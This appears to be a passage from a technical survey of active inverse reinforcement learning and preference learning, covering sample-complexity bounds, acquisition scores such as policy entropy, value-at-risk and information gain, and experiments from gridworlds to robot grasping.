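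- the error in the estimated expert policy, multiplied by how much worse the other actions are;
- the error in the estimated transition probabilities, multiplied by the value of the states they lead to.

Both errors shrink as the learner visits a state more often, so the learner can calculate how uncertain the reward still is for each action. The simpler version of AceIRL uses this uncertainty as an artificial reward and explores where the uncertainty is greatest. The full version estimates how much a planned exploration would reduce the uncertainty, and considers only policies that could still be optimal.

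Both versions need at most on the order of H⁵R²SA/ε² samples, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and ε the allowed error in the return, and rewards lie between 0 and R. A sample is one step together with the expert's recommended action. With 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions, rewards of at most 1 and an allowed error of 1, that is 8 million samples before logarithmic factors. The same bound holds for a learner that can jump to any state and samples all of them evenly, so in the worst case the theory guarantees only that clever exploration makes up for having to reach states one step at a time. A second bound for the full version can be lower when the best action in every state is clearly better than the next best.

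The simulations needed far fewer samples. The table shows the average number of samples before the learner's regret fell below 0.4, where 0 is the regret of the expert's policy and 1 is that of the worst possible policy.

| | Four Paths | Double Chain | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to any state, samples evenly | 1,900 | 1,980 | 43 |
| Walks at random | 17,840 | 23,640 | 45 |
| AceIRL, simple version | 24,180 | 16,240 | 46 |
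| AceIRL, full version | 10,780 | 11,580 | 48 |

Compared with random walking, the full version of AceIRL saved 40% of the samples in Four Paths and half in Double Chain, but none in the small grid. The simple version needed a third more samples than random walking in Four Paths, so going where uncertainty is greatest can be worse than exploring at random. Being able to jump to any state saved more samples than either version. In the first two tasks, AceIRL updated its plan every 50 episodes. When it updated every 200 episodes instead, the full version needed 16,160 samples in Four Paths, and its advantage over random walking almost disappeared.

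### Choosing the environment in which the expert acts

Experimental ambiguity remains when the learner can only watch the expert in one environment, but it shrinks if the learner can change the environment. In the mud example, the learner could build walls to lengthen the dry route. If that route takes 12 moves instead of four, its return is 3.14, and an expert who now goes through the mud shows that m is at most 5.86. If it takes eight moves, an expert who stays dry shows that m is at least 4.22. The original demonstration showed only that m is above 1.71, and these two narrow it to between 4.22 and 5.86.

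Amin and Singh analyze an extreme case, in which the learner can decide where every action leads and sees the expert's choice in every state. The learner first finds the best state by pairing states and letting the expert either stay or switch, which eliminates half the candidates each time. It finds the worst state in the same way. In each remaining state, it then offers the expert a choice between staying for good and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds so that each answer halves the range of possible rewards. For 100 states, about 21 environments are enough to find every reward to within 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the expert has to provide a complete policy for each environment, which adds up to as many as 2,100 separate answers.

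Amin and Singh consider such control over the environment unrealistic, so they also study a learner that must pick from a fixed set of environments. A simple rule is to pick the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining rewards. They prove that this rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible plan. They tested the approach in mazes with 100 squares, where the largest reward was 10. With a single maze, the estimated reward for at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best of many settings.

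These results assume a perfect expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) gives a guarantee for an expert who acts partly at random, in a known way, and shows only sample runs. The dynamics of an environment are its starting positions and transition probabilities. The learner has a fixed set of dynamics, for example a driving simulator with several road conditions. Each round, it chooses one and receives m demonstrations (here m is the number of runs, not the mud penalty). The goal is a reward that transfers, meaning that a policy optimised for it does well under all the dynamics in the set. The transfer error is the policy's loss under the dynamics it handles worst.

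The reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each direction in which the weights could change, the learner calculates how strongly a small change would alter the expert's behaviour under each dynamics. If the behaviour wouldn't change under some dynamics, demonstrations under those dynamics give no information about that direction. The learner first cycles through the dynamics until its estimate of the weights is roughly right. After that it always picks the dynamics that would add the most information about the directions in which its estimate is least certain.

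After n rounds, and up to logarithms, the transfer error is at most on the order of

d* × d_U / (n × m),

where d_U is the number of independent directions that the available dynamics can reveal and d* reflects how much the demonstrations vary for the information they carry. The error falls as 1/n, so halving it takes twice as many demonstrations. Many statistical errors fall only as 1/√n, and halving those takes four times as many. The error in the weights does fall as 1/√n here too. But a policy that is slightly off its optimum loses only about the square of that error, because returns are flat near the optimum.

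The size of the set of dynamics affects only the length of the first phase. If the learner kept taking the dynamics in turn throughout, and only one of them was informative, the bound would contain the number of dynamics in place of d_U. With 100 dynamics and 10 directions, that number is ten times as large as d_U. For dynamics outside the set, Villin and colleagues add a term for the directions that no available environment reveals. Further demonstrations can't reduce this term.

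The paper tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of unknown value. A learner that chose mazes actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The paper reports this fivefold saving, but its proof doesn't cover this version of the method, which skips the first phase. The version that used a third of its budget on the first phase caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The active learner often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. If such a maze is open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary square is worth more than another.

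The benefit of active learning depended on how the dynamics differed. When they all gave the same information, selection made no difference. When each was about equally different from the rest, the active learner chose them almost equally often. After 100 demonstrations, its worst loss on 1,000 new environments was only 9% lower than when the dynamics were taken in turn. When some dynamics were redundant and others unusual, the loss was 36% lower. All the experts were simulated and behaved just as the learner assumed, in environments small enough to solve exactly.

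### Comparisons

The same question arises with comparisons, where the learner has to decide which pairs of behaviours to show a judge. Most of the theory on comparisons is about language models, where each prompt comes with two or more possible answers.

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that choosing prompts at random can fail badly. In the paper's example, each of N prompts has two answers, and the first answer is always better by the same amount. The reward is a weighted sum of two features. On all prompts but one, the answers differ only in the first feature. On the remaining prompt, the better answer scores higher on the second feature and slightly lower on the first.

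A learner that labels T random prompts out of N will probably miss the odd prompt. If the judge prefers the first answer every time, the best-fitting reward puts all its weight on the first feature, and the learner then picks the worse answer on the odd prompt. This happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N, which is 98% for 100 labels and 10,000 prompts. The loss on that prompt is ln(N − 1), or about 9.2 in this example, and adding labels doesn't reduce it while T is far smaller than N.

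However, Das and colleagues judge the learner by its worst prompt. The learner is right on the other 9,999, so if users send all prompts equally often, its average loss is below 0.001. Random selection fails in this example only if rare cases matter a lot, as they do in safety work.

Their own method requests a comparison wherever the predicted difference between two answers is most uncertain. In the example, it queries the odd prompt by its second query at the latest. In general, its worst loss falls at least as fast as d × √(κ/T), up to logarithms and other constants, where d is the number of features and T is the number of labels. κ grows exponentially with the largest possible difference in reward, because a judge who almost always gives the same answer reveals little about how large the difference is. In the example, κ is about 100 million, so the formula gives no useful limit for 100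 labels, even though the method would do well.

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, consider a learner that receives prompts one at a time and requests a comparison of two answers only if its uncertainty about their difference in reward exceeds a threshold. Let Δ be the smallest difference in reward, over all prompts, between the best answer and any worse answer to the same prompt. With a threshold of about Δ/√d, the learner makes at most on the order of d²/Δ² queries, and its total regret is at most on the order of d²/Δ, however many prompts arrive.

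The number of queries stays finite because each one reduces the uncertainty in one direction, and there are only d independent directions. After enough queries, every difference is below the threshold, and the remaining error is too small to make a worse answer look best. With 10 features and a gap of 0.1, d²/Δ² is 10,000, whether there are a thousand prompts or a billion. This figure leaves out constants. If the features and weights have a size of at most 1, a more exact formula in the proof gives about 840,000.

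This is compatible with Tucker and colleagues' result that the number of labels worth buying grows as n^(2/3), where n is the length of the task, because their worst case allows the gap Δ to shrink as the task gets longer, while Ji and colleagues fix it. The learner also has to know Δ in advance or try several values. For real text, where two answers can be almost equally good, Δ may be close to zero, which would make the bound very large.

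*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) replaces the worst case with a measure of how hard the particular problem is. The learner has to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair in a pool. For each pair, it keeps an interval that probably contains the true difference in reward. An interval from 2 to 6 is wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so it already shows which answer is better. An interval from −0.5 to 1 is narrower but includes zero, so either answer could be better, and another label is more useful there. Methods that choose pairs only by the width of the interval would pick the first pair.

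Their measure of difficulty is

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of V(z, λ) / (z·θ*)².

z is the difference in features between the two answers of a pair, θ* is the vector of true weights, and z·θ* is the true difference in reward. λ is now the share of labels that each pair receives, and V is the variance per label of the estimated difference. A pair is hard if its estimate varies a lot compared with the true difference, and ρ* is the difficulty of the hardest pair under the best division of labels. The leading term of their bound is proportional to ρ*, up to logarithms. They also prove that no method can do much better on this term as long as the judge's preferences aren't too lopsided. If no difference in reward exceeds 5, the gap between this term and the minimum they prove is a factor of about 19.

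Suppose each of d pairs depends on its own feature, and the true difference is 1 in all pairs but one, where it is ε. A method that reduces all uncertainty evenly needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it estimates every pair's difference as precisely as the hardest one requires. A simple rule that favors pairs whose intervals extend far across zero needs only on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

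The general guarantee applies to a more complicated algorithm, which starts with a warm-up that collects labels without regard to the answers. With only 10 features and 10 pairs, the formula for the warm-up requires more than a million labels. The algorithm also repeats all the queries of its main phase at the end, because the proof doesn't cover fitting the final reward to questions chosen in response to earlier answers. The simple rule needs neither the warm-up nor the repeated queries, but Zhao and Jun analyse it only for the example. Even there, half of the 200 labels go to a pair whose answers differ by 0.1, which an agent could leave undecided if the only goal is good behaviour.

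### Noise, shared structure and a wrong model of the expert

If each answer can rule out a fixed share of the remaining rewards, the number of answers needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate rewards. This requires that the expert's answers in some states help predict its answers in others. If every policy is possible, a problem with 1,000 states and two actions has 2^1000 policies, and the learner has to ask in all 1,000 states because the expert's choice in one doesn't help predict its choice in the next. Melo and Lopes see "little hope" of more than a negligible gain from active selection in this case. A designer can make savings possible by giving the learner a short list of features or candidate rewards, but this may exclude the true reward.

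If an expert's answers get noisier near the decision boundary, active learning reduces the number of queries by at most a constant factor. An expert who errs at a fixed rate multiplies the number of queries, as in the calculation with 500 candidates, but that number still grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A Boltzmann-rational expert errs more often when the actions' values are closer. With β = 1, a majority of 11 answers identifies the better of two actions with 95% probability if their values differ by 1. If they differ by 0.1, it takes about 1,100 answers, whichever method chooses the questions. The method can save queries only by asking fewer questions elsewhere or by leaving comparisons between actions with similar values unresolved.

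If the learner has the wrong model of the expert, active selection can make it confident in the wrong reward sooner than random selection would. Suppose two candidate rewards remain and disagree only at one junction, where the true reward favours going right but the expert habitually goes left. The learner assumes that the expert picks the better of the two actions 80% of the time, so each "left" answer makes the wrong candidate four times as likely relative to the true one. After five such answers, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the wrong candidate. Generalised binary search would ask at this junction every time, because the candidates agree everywhere else. A learner that chose among 100 junctions at random would ask there about once in 100 queries and would stay unsure for much longer.

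Melo and Lopes exclude this case by requiring the learner to overestimate the expert's error rate in every state, which is impossible where the expert is always wrong. Villin and colleagues allow for a wrong model, such as a wrong estimate of how randomly the expert acts. Their guarantee then includes an extra error that more demonstrations don't reduce, proportional to how far the expert falls short of the behaviour the learner assumes.

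## Choosing which situations an expert demonstrates

A learner with a short list of candidate rewards can shorten the list with each answer. If the reward can take any value, the learner has no such list and needs another way to choose queries. Researchers have proposed several acquisition functions for this and tested them on simulated experts. Because the experimenters know the true reward, they can measure exactly how much reward the apprentice policy loses.

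### Asking where behaviour is hard to predict

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced active learning to IRL. Their learner knows where every action leads and assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert. It starts with a few demonstrated actions and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior.
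2. For each sampled reward, calculate how likely the expert would be to take each action in each state.
3. Score each state by how much these probabilities vary across the sample, and ask the expert what to do in the highest-scoring state.
4. Add the answer to the data and start again.

For the score, the learner divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bins. Let μ_k(s,a) be the share of sampled rewards for which the probability of action a in state s falls into bin k. With A actions,

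policy entropy(s) = −(1/A) × Σ μ_k(s,a) log μ_k(s,a), summed over all actions and bins.

The score is zero if all the sampled rewards predict the same behaviour in a state, even if the rewards themselves differ widely.

The first test is a line of 21 states, numbered from −1.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, where the agent can move left or right. The reward is −(x − 0.15)², which peaks between the states 0.1 and 0.2. The learner is told only that the reward is a quadratic function. The initial demonstration covers three states at each end, where the expert moves inwards, so the peak must lie between −0.8 and 0.8. That leaves 16 places where the expert's moves could switch from right to left.

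The learner first asks about state 0. The expert moves right, which leaves eight places where the policy could switch from right to left. At 0.3 the expert moves left, which leaves three. The answers at 0.1 (right) and 0.2 (left) then determine the policy in every state. Bisection also needs four questions to separate 16 possibilities. The learner behaves similarly without being programmed to bisect, because the sampled rewards disagree most near the middle of the uncertain stretch. Random selection without repeats would need about 11 queries on average, because it has to query both 0.1 and 0.2.

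Lopes and colleagues then compared their method with random selection on two larger grids, with 50 trials on each. On the 15 × 15 grid, the learner had to identify the goal square, and active selection reached the same error as random selection with about a third of the labels. On the 10 × 10 grid, every square had its own independent reward, and active selection had no apparent advantage.

The difference is how much one answer reveals about other squares. If only the goal's position is unknown and the expert moves left from the middle of the grid, the goal must be to the left, which helps predict the expert's moves in many other squares. If every square has an independent reward, almost any policy is possible, and Melo and Lopes also expected little benefit from active selection in this case. Lopes and colleagues expect selection to help again if the prior links the rewards of different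 squares, for example by making neighbours likely to have similar rewards.

Policy entropy also has a weakness when the aim is a good apprentice policy, because it measures uncertainty about the expert's exact action probabilities rather than about which action is best. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with two states and an expert with β = 2. In the first state, two actions are each worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise, so the learner doesn't know which is better. This state scores 0.86 bits. In the second state, one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1. This state scores higher, at 1 bit, even though the learner already knows which action is better.

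That score assumes that every distinct probability gets its own bin. With the ten bins that Bajgar and colleagues use in their experiments, the second state would score zero, because the expert takes the better action more than 99.9% of the time in both cases. But if the values are closer, so that one action is better by either 0.5 or 1.5, the expert takes it with probability 0.73 or 0.95. These probabilities fall into different bins, so the state scores 1 bit even though the best action is already known.

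### Asking where the answer would improve the policy

A more direct approach is to calculate how much reward each answer would add. In 2011, Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, adapted a score called expected myopic gain to questions about actions:

gain(s) = Σ P(a|s) × [V(policy after the answer) − V(policy before it)], summed over the possible answers a.

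P(a|s) is the probability of answer a under the current posterior. V is the expected return from the agent's current state, and the learner calculates both values using the posterior it would have after receiving the answer.

In the mud example with m equally likely to be 1 or 3, the learner takes the dry route unless it learns more about m. It can ask an expert with β = 1 which way to go from the start. If the expert chooses the dry route, which happens 56% of the time, the learner keeps to that route. If the expert chooses the mud, the probability that m is 1 rises to 0.76. The muddy route is then worth 7.51, against 7.29 for the dry one, so switching gains 0.22. The expected gain from asking is 0.44 × 0.22, or about 0.10. With a more careful expert (β = 5), the expected gain is 0.34, close to the 0.355 the learner would gain from knowing m exactly.

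If the learner may ask only one question, no other score can do better on average. Over several questions, another score can do better because this one evaluates each question separately. An agent that weighs reward labels one at a time stops requesting them too early for the same reason.

Cohn and colleagues compared the gain score with policy entropy in a grid of 441 squares that contained two regions, each either attractive or repellent. There were 2,500 possible reward functions, the simulated expert never made mistakes, and the learner could ask up to five questions. At a discount rate of 0.2, the gain score did clearly better, and policy entropy did about as well as random selection. Only rewards near the start matter at such a low rate, and policy entropy ignores where the agent starts. At a rate of 0.99, policy entropy was better on the fourth and fifth questions. At 0.999, the gain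 score was better again. The agent then spends so long at the goal that a few steps through a penalty region hardly matter, and the questions selected by gain score focused on locating the goal.

The gain score is slow to compute because the learner has to plan a new policy for each possible answer. In a driving simulation, scoring one question took about 200 times as long as with policy entropy. If the learner had less than about three seconds to choose a question, it did better with policy entropy, which let it consider many more candidates. A hybrid method ranked 16 random questions by policy entropy, then calculated the gain for as many of the top ones as time allowed. It did at least as well as either method at every time limit.

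In 2018, Daniel Brown, Yuchen Cui and Scott Niekum proposed a more cautious rule, based on how badly the apprentice policy could perform. For each state, the learner calculates the policy's regret from that state under every sampled reward. It then takes a high percentile of these regrets, such as the 95th, known as the value-at-risk, and asks the expert to demonstrate from the state where the value-at-risk is highest. Bajgar and colleagues describe this rule as a rival to their own methods.

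The regret from a state includes the effect of later mistakes, so this rule can ask too early along a route. Suppose a first state always leads to a second. In the first, one action earns 2 and the other loses 2. In the second, one earns 10 and the other loses 10. The learner doesn't know which action is which in either state. With a discount rate of 0.9, the value-at-risk is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 in the first state and 20 in the second, so the learner asks about the first. If runs start equally often in both states, a perfect expert's answer in the first state reduces the average regret from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas an answer in the second would have reduced it to 1.

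This problem disappears if the expert gives a full demonstration starting from the first state, because the demonstration also passes through the second state. Bajgar and colleagues, who constructed the example, still consider value-at-risk a strong method, and their experiments support this.

### The jail

When the expert demonstrates a whole route, the learner chooses only where the route starts. Sehee Kweon, Himchan Hwang and Frank Park proposed a score for this case in 2023. In Bajgar and colleagues' description, the learner predicts the expert's route from each possible start and adds up the entropy of the predicted actions along the way:

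action entropy(s₀) = E[ Σ H(predicted action in s_t) ], summed over the states s_t on the route.

This is uncertainty sampling applied to routes. It doesn't distinguish between being unsure of the expert's route because the rewards are unknown and being unsure because the expert has several equally good routes. Bajgar and colleagues show this in a 6 × 6 grid. Ordinary squares carry a penalty of 1, and the goal gives a reward of 100. The penalties for mud, water and lava are unknown, each somewhere between 0 and 100. One corner is a jail that the agent can enter but never leave.

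The agent can move in four directions or stay put. In the jail, all five actions have the same result, so a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses each with probability 0.2, whatever the penalties are. The entropy of that choice is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the highest possible with five actions. A demonstration that starts in the jail also never reaches the goal, so Bajgar, Gould and colleagues cut it off after 15 steps in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). At 2.32 bits per step, the jail scores about 35 bits, the highest score any start can have.

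The learner therefore asks for a demonstration that starts in the jail, sees 15 random actions, learns nothing about mud, water or lava, and asks for the same demonstration again. The jail scores zero on expected information gain, because knowing the reward would not reduce the 2.32 bits of uncertainty about each action.

The same problem occurs in ordinary grids, so forbidding questions about the jail would not fully solve it. Bajgar and colleagues found that in random 8 × 8 grids, action entropy produced little further improvement after about 50 queries. It kept choosing squares where several actions were about equally good.

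### Information about the reward or about mistakes

Bajgar and colleagues propose two scores based on expected information gain. The first, Reward-EIG, measures how much a demonstration τ should reveal about the reward r:

Reward-EIG(s₀) = E[ log p(τ | r, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀, D) ].

To estimate how informative a demonstration would be, the learner draws a reward from the posterior, simulates a demonstration by an expert with that reward, and compares the demonstration's likelihood under that reward with its average likelihood over the posterior. A demonstration is informative if it fits some plausible rewards much better than others. This score suits someone who wants to know the reward itself, but when the goal is an apprentice policy, it can waste labels on penalties the learner already knows to avoid.

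The second score, PAC-EIG, is designed for apprentice policies. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the policy's regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior.

Gathering information about the policy's total regret can fail to achieve this goal, though it is the obvious approach. Suppose that one action is worth 0 and the other two are worth 50 and −100, but the learner doesn't know which of those two is which. It plays safe and takes the action worth 0. Its regret is certain to be 50, so no question can provide information about the regret, even though a single answer could show the learner how to gain 50.

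PAC-EIG instead compares the apprentice's action in each state with every alternative. The apprentice's action is

- correct if the alternative is no better;
- approximately correct if the alternative is better by less than (1 − γ)ε, where γ is the discount rate;
- not correct if the alternative is better by (1 − γ)ε or more.

The learner asks for the demonstration that should reveal the most about which of these is true across all states. In the example with 50 and −100, it would ask for a demonstration because either risky action might be much better than the safe one. In the mud example with m between 2 and 5, it would not ask about the mud because the dry route is better for every possible m. The factor 1 − γ accounts for small losses adding up, since a policy that loses less than (1 − γ)ε at each step loses less than ε in total.

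The proof that this works has three steps. If no policy meets the PAC condition yet, there must be a state where the apprentice's action is not correct with probability at least δ/S, where S is the number of states. An expert's answer in that state provides at least a certain minimum of information, because the expert would behave differently depending on whether the action is correct. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't go on gaining information forever. With A actions, the expected number of queries is at most

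4 ln 3 × A³ × (A − 1)⁴ × S² / (δ × (1 − e^(−β(1 − γ)ε))²).

The paper presents this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with Boltzmann-rational experts that doesn't assume the reward comes from a short list, and it doesn't claim that the bound is tight. For a grid of 100 squares with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 9 trillion queries, because the initial uncertainty can be up to about 3,170 bits and the proof guarantees only 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits per answer. In practice, the bound means that PAC-EIG can't get stuck in a place like the jail.

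In the jail grid experiment, Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG both produced an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. In random 10 × 10 grids with only two possible starting squares, the best method was a variant of PAC-EIG that multiplies each possible mistake by how often the apprentice expects to visit that state. It reached zero regret and met the PAC condition within about 50 single-state queries. Plain PAC-EIG did only about as well as Reward-EIG and value-at-risk, so the improvement came from giving little weight to states the apprentice rarely visits. This also explains why the gain score of Cohn and colleagues did well when few states mattered.

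In the 8 × 8 grids, where runs could start anywhere, Reward-EIG and the PAC scores performed similarly. They led to lower regret than policy entropy and action entropy, and about the same regret as value-at-risk. If every part of the task matters, an older score such as value-at-risk may work as well as one with a guarantee.

Computation was slow for such small problems. In the 10 × 10 grid, a single processor thread took about five minutes between queries, almost all of it spent sampling the posterior. If the expert had to wait and was paid $50 an hour, each label would cost about $4 more. Asking several questions at once would avoid most of the waiting, but the experiments didn't test this.

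### One demonstration or nine separate answers

An expert can demonstrate a whole route or name the best action in one state at a time. In the workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues compared the two, using expected information gain to choose the queries. The learner learned more from a whole demonstration than from a single answer. But it learned more from separate answers when it could query as many states as a demonstration had steps, about nine on average. It could choose each of those states, whereas a demonstration also passes through states where the learner can already predict the expert's action.

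A whole demonstration is therefore clearly better if it costs as much as one separate answer, but separate answers are better if it costs as much as nine. In driving, demonstrations probably cost less per decision than separate answers. In the jail grid, whole demonstrations lost most of their advantage because nearly all the information came from a few squares, and a single well-chosen action captured most of it.

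The same paper found that expected information gain outperformed random selection in 7 × 7 grids where each square had an independent reward. This seems to conflict with Lopes and colleagues' result for independent rewards. The two tests used different scores, and in the newer grids some squares ended the run, so the choice of starting square may have mattered more. Neither experiment isolates the cause of the difference, but the results suggest that active selection can sometimes help even when rewards are independent.

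### Beyond small grids

The scores above all rely on a good posterior, and the usual sampling methods become too slow in larger tasks. In August 2026, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented a faster method called QVIRL. It trains a neural network to output a mean and an uncertainty for the optimal value Q∗ of each action in each state, and to estimate how these values are correlated. The reward then follows from

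R(s,a) = Q∗(s,a) − γ × E[ max Q∗(s′,a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Going from values to rewards takes one step. Going from rewards to values means solving the whole task, which older methods had to do again and again.

The first experiment compared QVIRL with slow but accurate sampling in small grids. The learner used Reward-EIG to choose up to 30 demonstrations of five steps each, and it did almost as well with QVIRL as with sampling. With AVRIL, an earlier fast method, it stopped improving after about ten queries. In a separate test of the posteriors, AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time, compared with 90% for QVIRL. An overconfident posterior is especially harmful in active learning, because the learner stops requesting demonstrations that would correct its errors.

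The larger test was Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land between two flags. Eight numbers describe each state, including the craft's position, speed and angle. The learner started with one full demonstration. For each query it chose one of 100 starting states from the expert's flights, and the expert continued from there for ten steps. Over ten runs, both Reward-EIG and value-at-risk clearly outperformed random selection. The paper plots the learning curves but doesn't report how many demonstrations were saved. It didn't test PAC-EIG on this task.

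This shows that active IRL can help when there are far too many states to list. However, the experimenters modified the simulator so that a flight could begin in any state they chose, and a real spacecraft or car can't start mid-manoeuvre on demand.

### Copying the expert without inferring a reward

In active imitation learning, a learner can also ask the expert for actions and copy them without working out what the expert wants. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2012) treats this as classification, with states as the items and the expert's actions as the labels. The learner needs a simulator to try out policies, but it doesn't need an exact model of where actions lead or a way to compute optimal plans.

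The main difficulty is choosing the pool of states from which the learner picks its questions. The learner should ask about states that the expert would visit, but it can't find out which those are without asking the expert to act. If it considers all possible states equally, it will often ask about states where no action can help, such as a bicycle that is already falling and can't be saved.

Judah and colleagues use the learner's own policies to find relevant states. The learner trains five policies on different random samples of the answers so far and runs them in the simulator. It then asks about a state that these runs visit often and on which a committee of policies disagrees. As the policies improve, their runs become more like the expert's, and the questions become more relevant.

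In one test, the learner had to balance a pole on a moving cart. It needed 30 to 35 queries to reach optimal performance, whereas a learner that asked for the expert's action at every step of a run needed about 100 to get close. Learners that chose from all possible states did poorly, whether they chose at random or by disagreement. They did even worse on a simulated bicycle, which has more hopeless states. Disagreement therefore helps only when choosing among states that matter for the task.

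The label bound for an idealised version of the method assumes that the learner can represent a policy that matches the expert exactly and that the underlying classification problem suits active learning. To keep regret below ε over runs of T steps, passive imitation then needs at most on the order of T³/ε labels, while active imitation needs on the order of T × log(T³/ε). For 100 steps and ε = 1, that is a million labels compared with about 1,400, ignoring constants. The measured saving on the pole task was only about threefold.

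Imitation avoids most of the computation in IRL, but the learner learns less. If someone builds a wall that makes the dry route longer, a learner that has copied the detour around the mud can't tell whether the detour is still worth taking. A learner with an estimate of m can work out the new best route, although the ambiguity of rewards limits how far such estimates transfer. An IRL learner can also do better than an expert who sometimes errs, because it aims for what the expert values instead of copying the errors.

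### What a simulated expert leaves out

In most of these experiments, the simulated expert behaved just as the learner assumed, and the learner often knew β exactly. Bajgar and colleagues tested what happens when β is wrong, though only with demonstrations that the learner had not chosen. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed that the expert was less reliable than it was. Underestimating β slightly was generally safer than overestimating it. When the learner chooses what to ask, a wrong β would also distort its choices.

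The simulated experts also pursued one fixed reward throughout, which people often don't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who visits several places in turn before going to a final destination. A single reward for each square describes such behaviour poorly, so the paper's model divides the behaviour into subgoals. A learner without such a model might treat a change of goal as noise and keep querying the expert about it.

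These experiments measure the expert's effort by the number of queries. The expert is a program that answers every query equally fast, whereas a person would first have to understand the situation. Cohn and colleagues suggest showing a driver a short video or an annotated picture instead of the 68 numbers that describe a state in their simulation, but they left tests with people to later work. In the pole task, the learner's most useful questions were about situations close to the point where the expert switches from pushing left to pushing right. The program had a fixed rule for these questions, but a person would probably find them the hardest to answer quickly and consistently.

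## Choosing which robot behaviours people compare

People may guess when they have to choose between two nearly identical robot movements, a problem that doesn't arise with simulated experts. This matters most when people score or compare behaviour instead of demonstrating it, because the learner then chooses what to show them. The question with the highest acquisition score can be nearly useless if the person can't answer it reliably.

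### Rating a robot's grasps

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) taught a five-fingered robot hand to pick up a small box filled with metal weights. A good grasp is hard to define in advance, and the robot had no camera and had to rely on the forces at its fingertips. An expert therefore watched some of the attempts and rated each one from −1,000 to 1,000.

The learner predicts ratings with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown quantity from similar cases and gives an uncertainty for each estimate. Grasps with similar fingertip forces get similar predictions, and the uncertainty grows with distance from the grasps that the expert has rated. The robot improves its grasp by reinforcement learning, with the predicted ratings as rewards. After every 15 attempts, the learner goes through these steps:

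1. For every grasp so far, calculate the probability that its rating would beat the best rating yet.
2. Take the grasp with the highest probability. If the expert has already rated it, stop asking until the next round.
3. Otherwise, divide the uncertainty of the predicted rating by the typical size of the expert's errors. If the result is above a threshold λ, repeat the grasp in front of the expert and ask for a rating. If it isn't, stop.
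4. Update the model and return to step 1.

The threshold keeps the learner from requesting ratings that would mostly reflect the expert's noise. In a simulated reaching task, the expert's errors had a standard deviation of 20, so with λ = 1.5 the learner requested a rating only when its own uncertainty was above 30. Raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of ratings and moderately reduced performance. With a much higher threshold, the robot failed to learn the task.

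In three trials on the real robot, the expert rated six, 12 and 27 of the 150 grasps, and the robot learned a good grasp each time. The third trial took more ratings because a thumb joint broke and the robot had to find a different grip. The new grip produced forces unlike any the expert had rated, so the learner requested more ratings. A reward function that the researchers wrote by hand taught the robot to lift the box but not to keep it in the intended orientation. The ratings from the first trial were also enough to teach the robot to pick up a pestle. The trials show that an expert doesn't have to rate every attempt, but not whether rating six or 12 randomly chosen grasps would have worked as well.

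Daniel and colleagues also had a person and a program rate a robot's performance on the same simulated reaching task, and the robot learned about equally well from both. This supports using simulated labellers, but the task was easy to judge because only the distance between the hand and a target mattered.

A rating can provide more information than a comparison. Daniel and colleagues cite a review by psychologist George Miller, who found that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when they judge something on a single dimension, whereas a choice between two options conveys at most one bit. But ratings are noisy, and people have to use the scale consistently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that in some tasks comparisons were easier for people to give and just as useful. Most later work on robots uses comparisons.

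Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2015) later added an acquisition function called expected policy divergence, which favours ratings that are likely to change the robot's policy. They tested it on a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum.

### Dividing up the possible rewards

When people compare behaviours, an obvious rule is to ask the question that should rule out the most rewards. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues developed such a rule, called volume removal, in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) and tested it on driving. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and the learner must find the weights. The learner generates two manoeuvres that a real car could perform, and a person picks the better one. The learner then multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights by the chance that a person with those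 weights would have given that answer. This reduces the total probability, and the amount lost is the volume removed.

Let P(A) and P(B) be the predicted probabilities of the two answers, averaged over all candidates. Answer A occurs with probability P(A) and leaves a share P(A) of the total, and the same is true of B. Therefore

expected volume removed = 1 − P(A)² − P(B)².

This is highest, at 0.5, when both answers are equally likely. In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues' learner approached the true weights faster than learners that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate their own manoeuvres.

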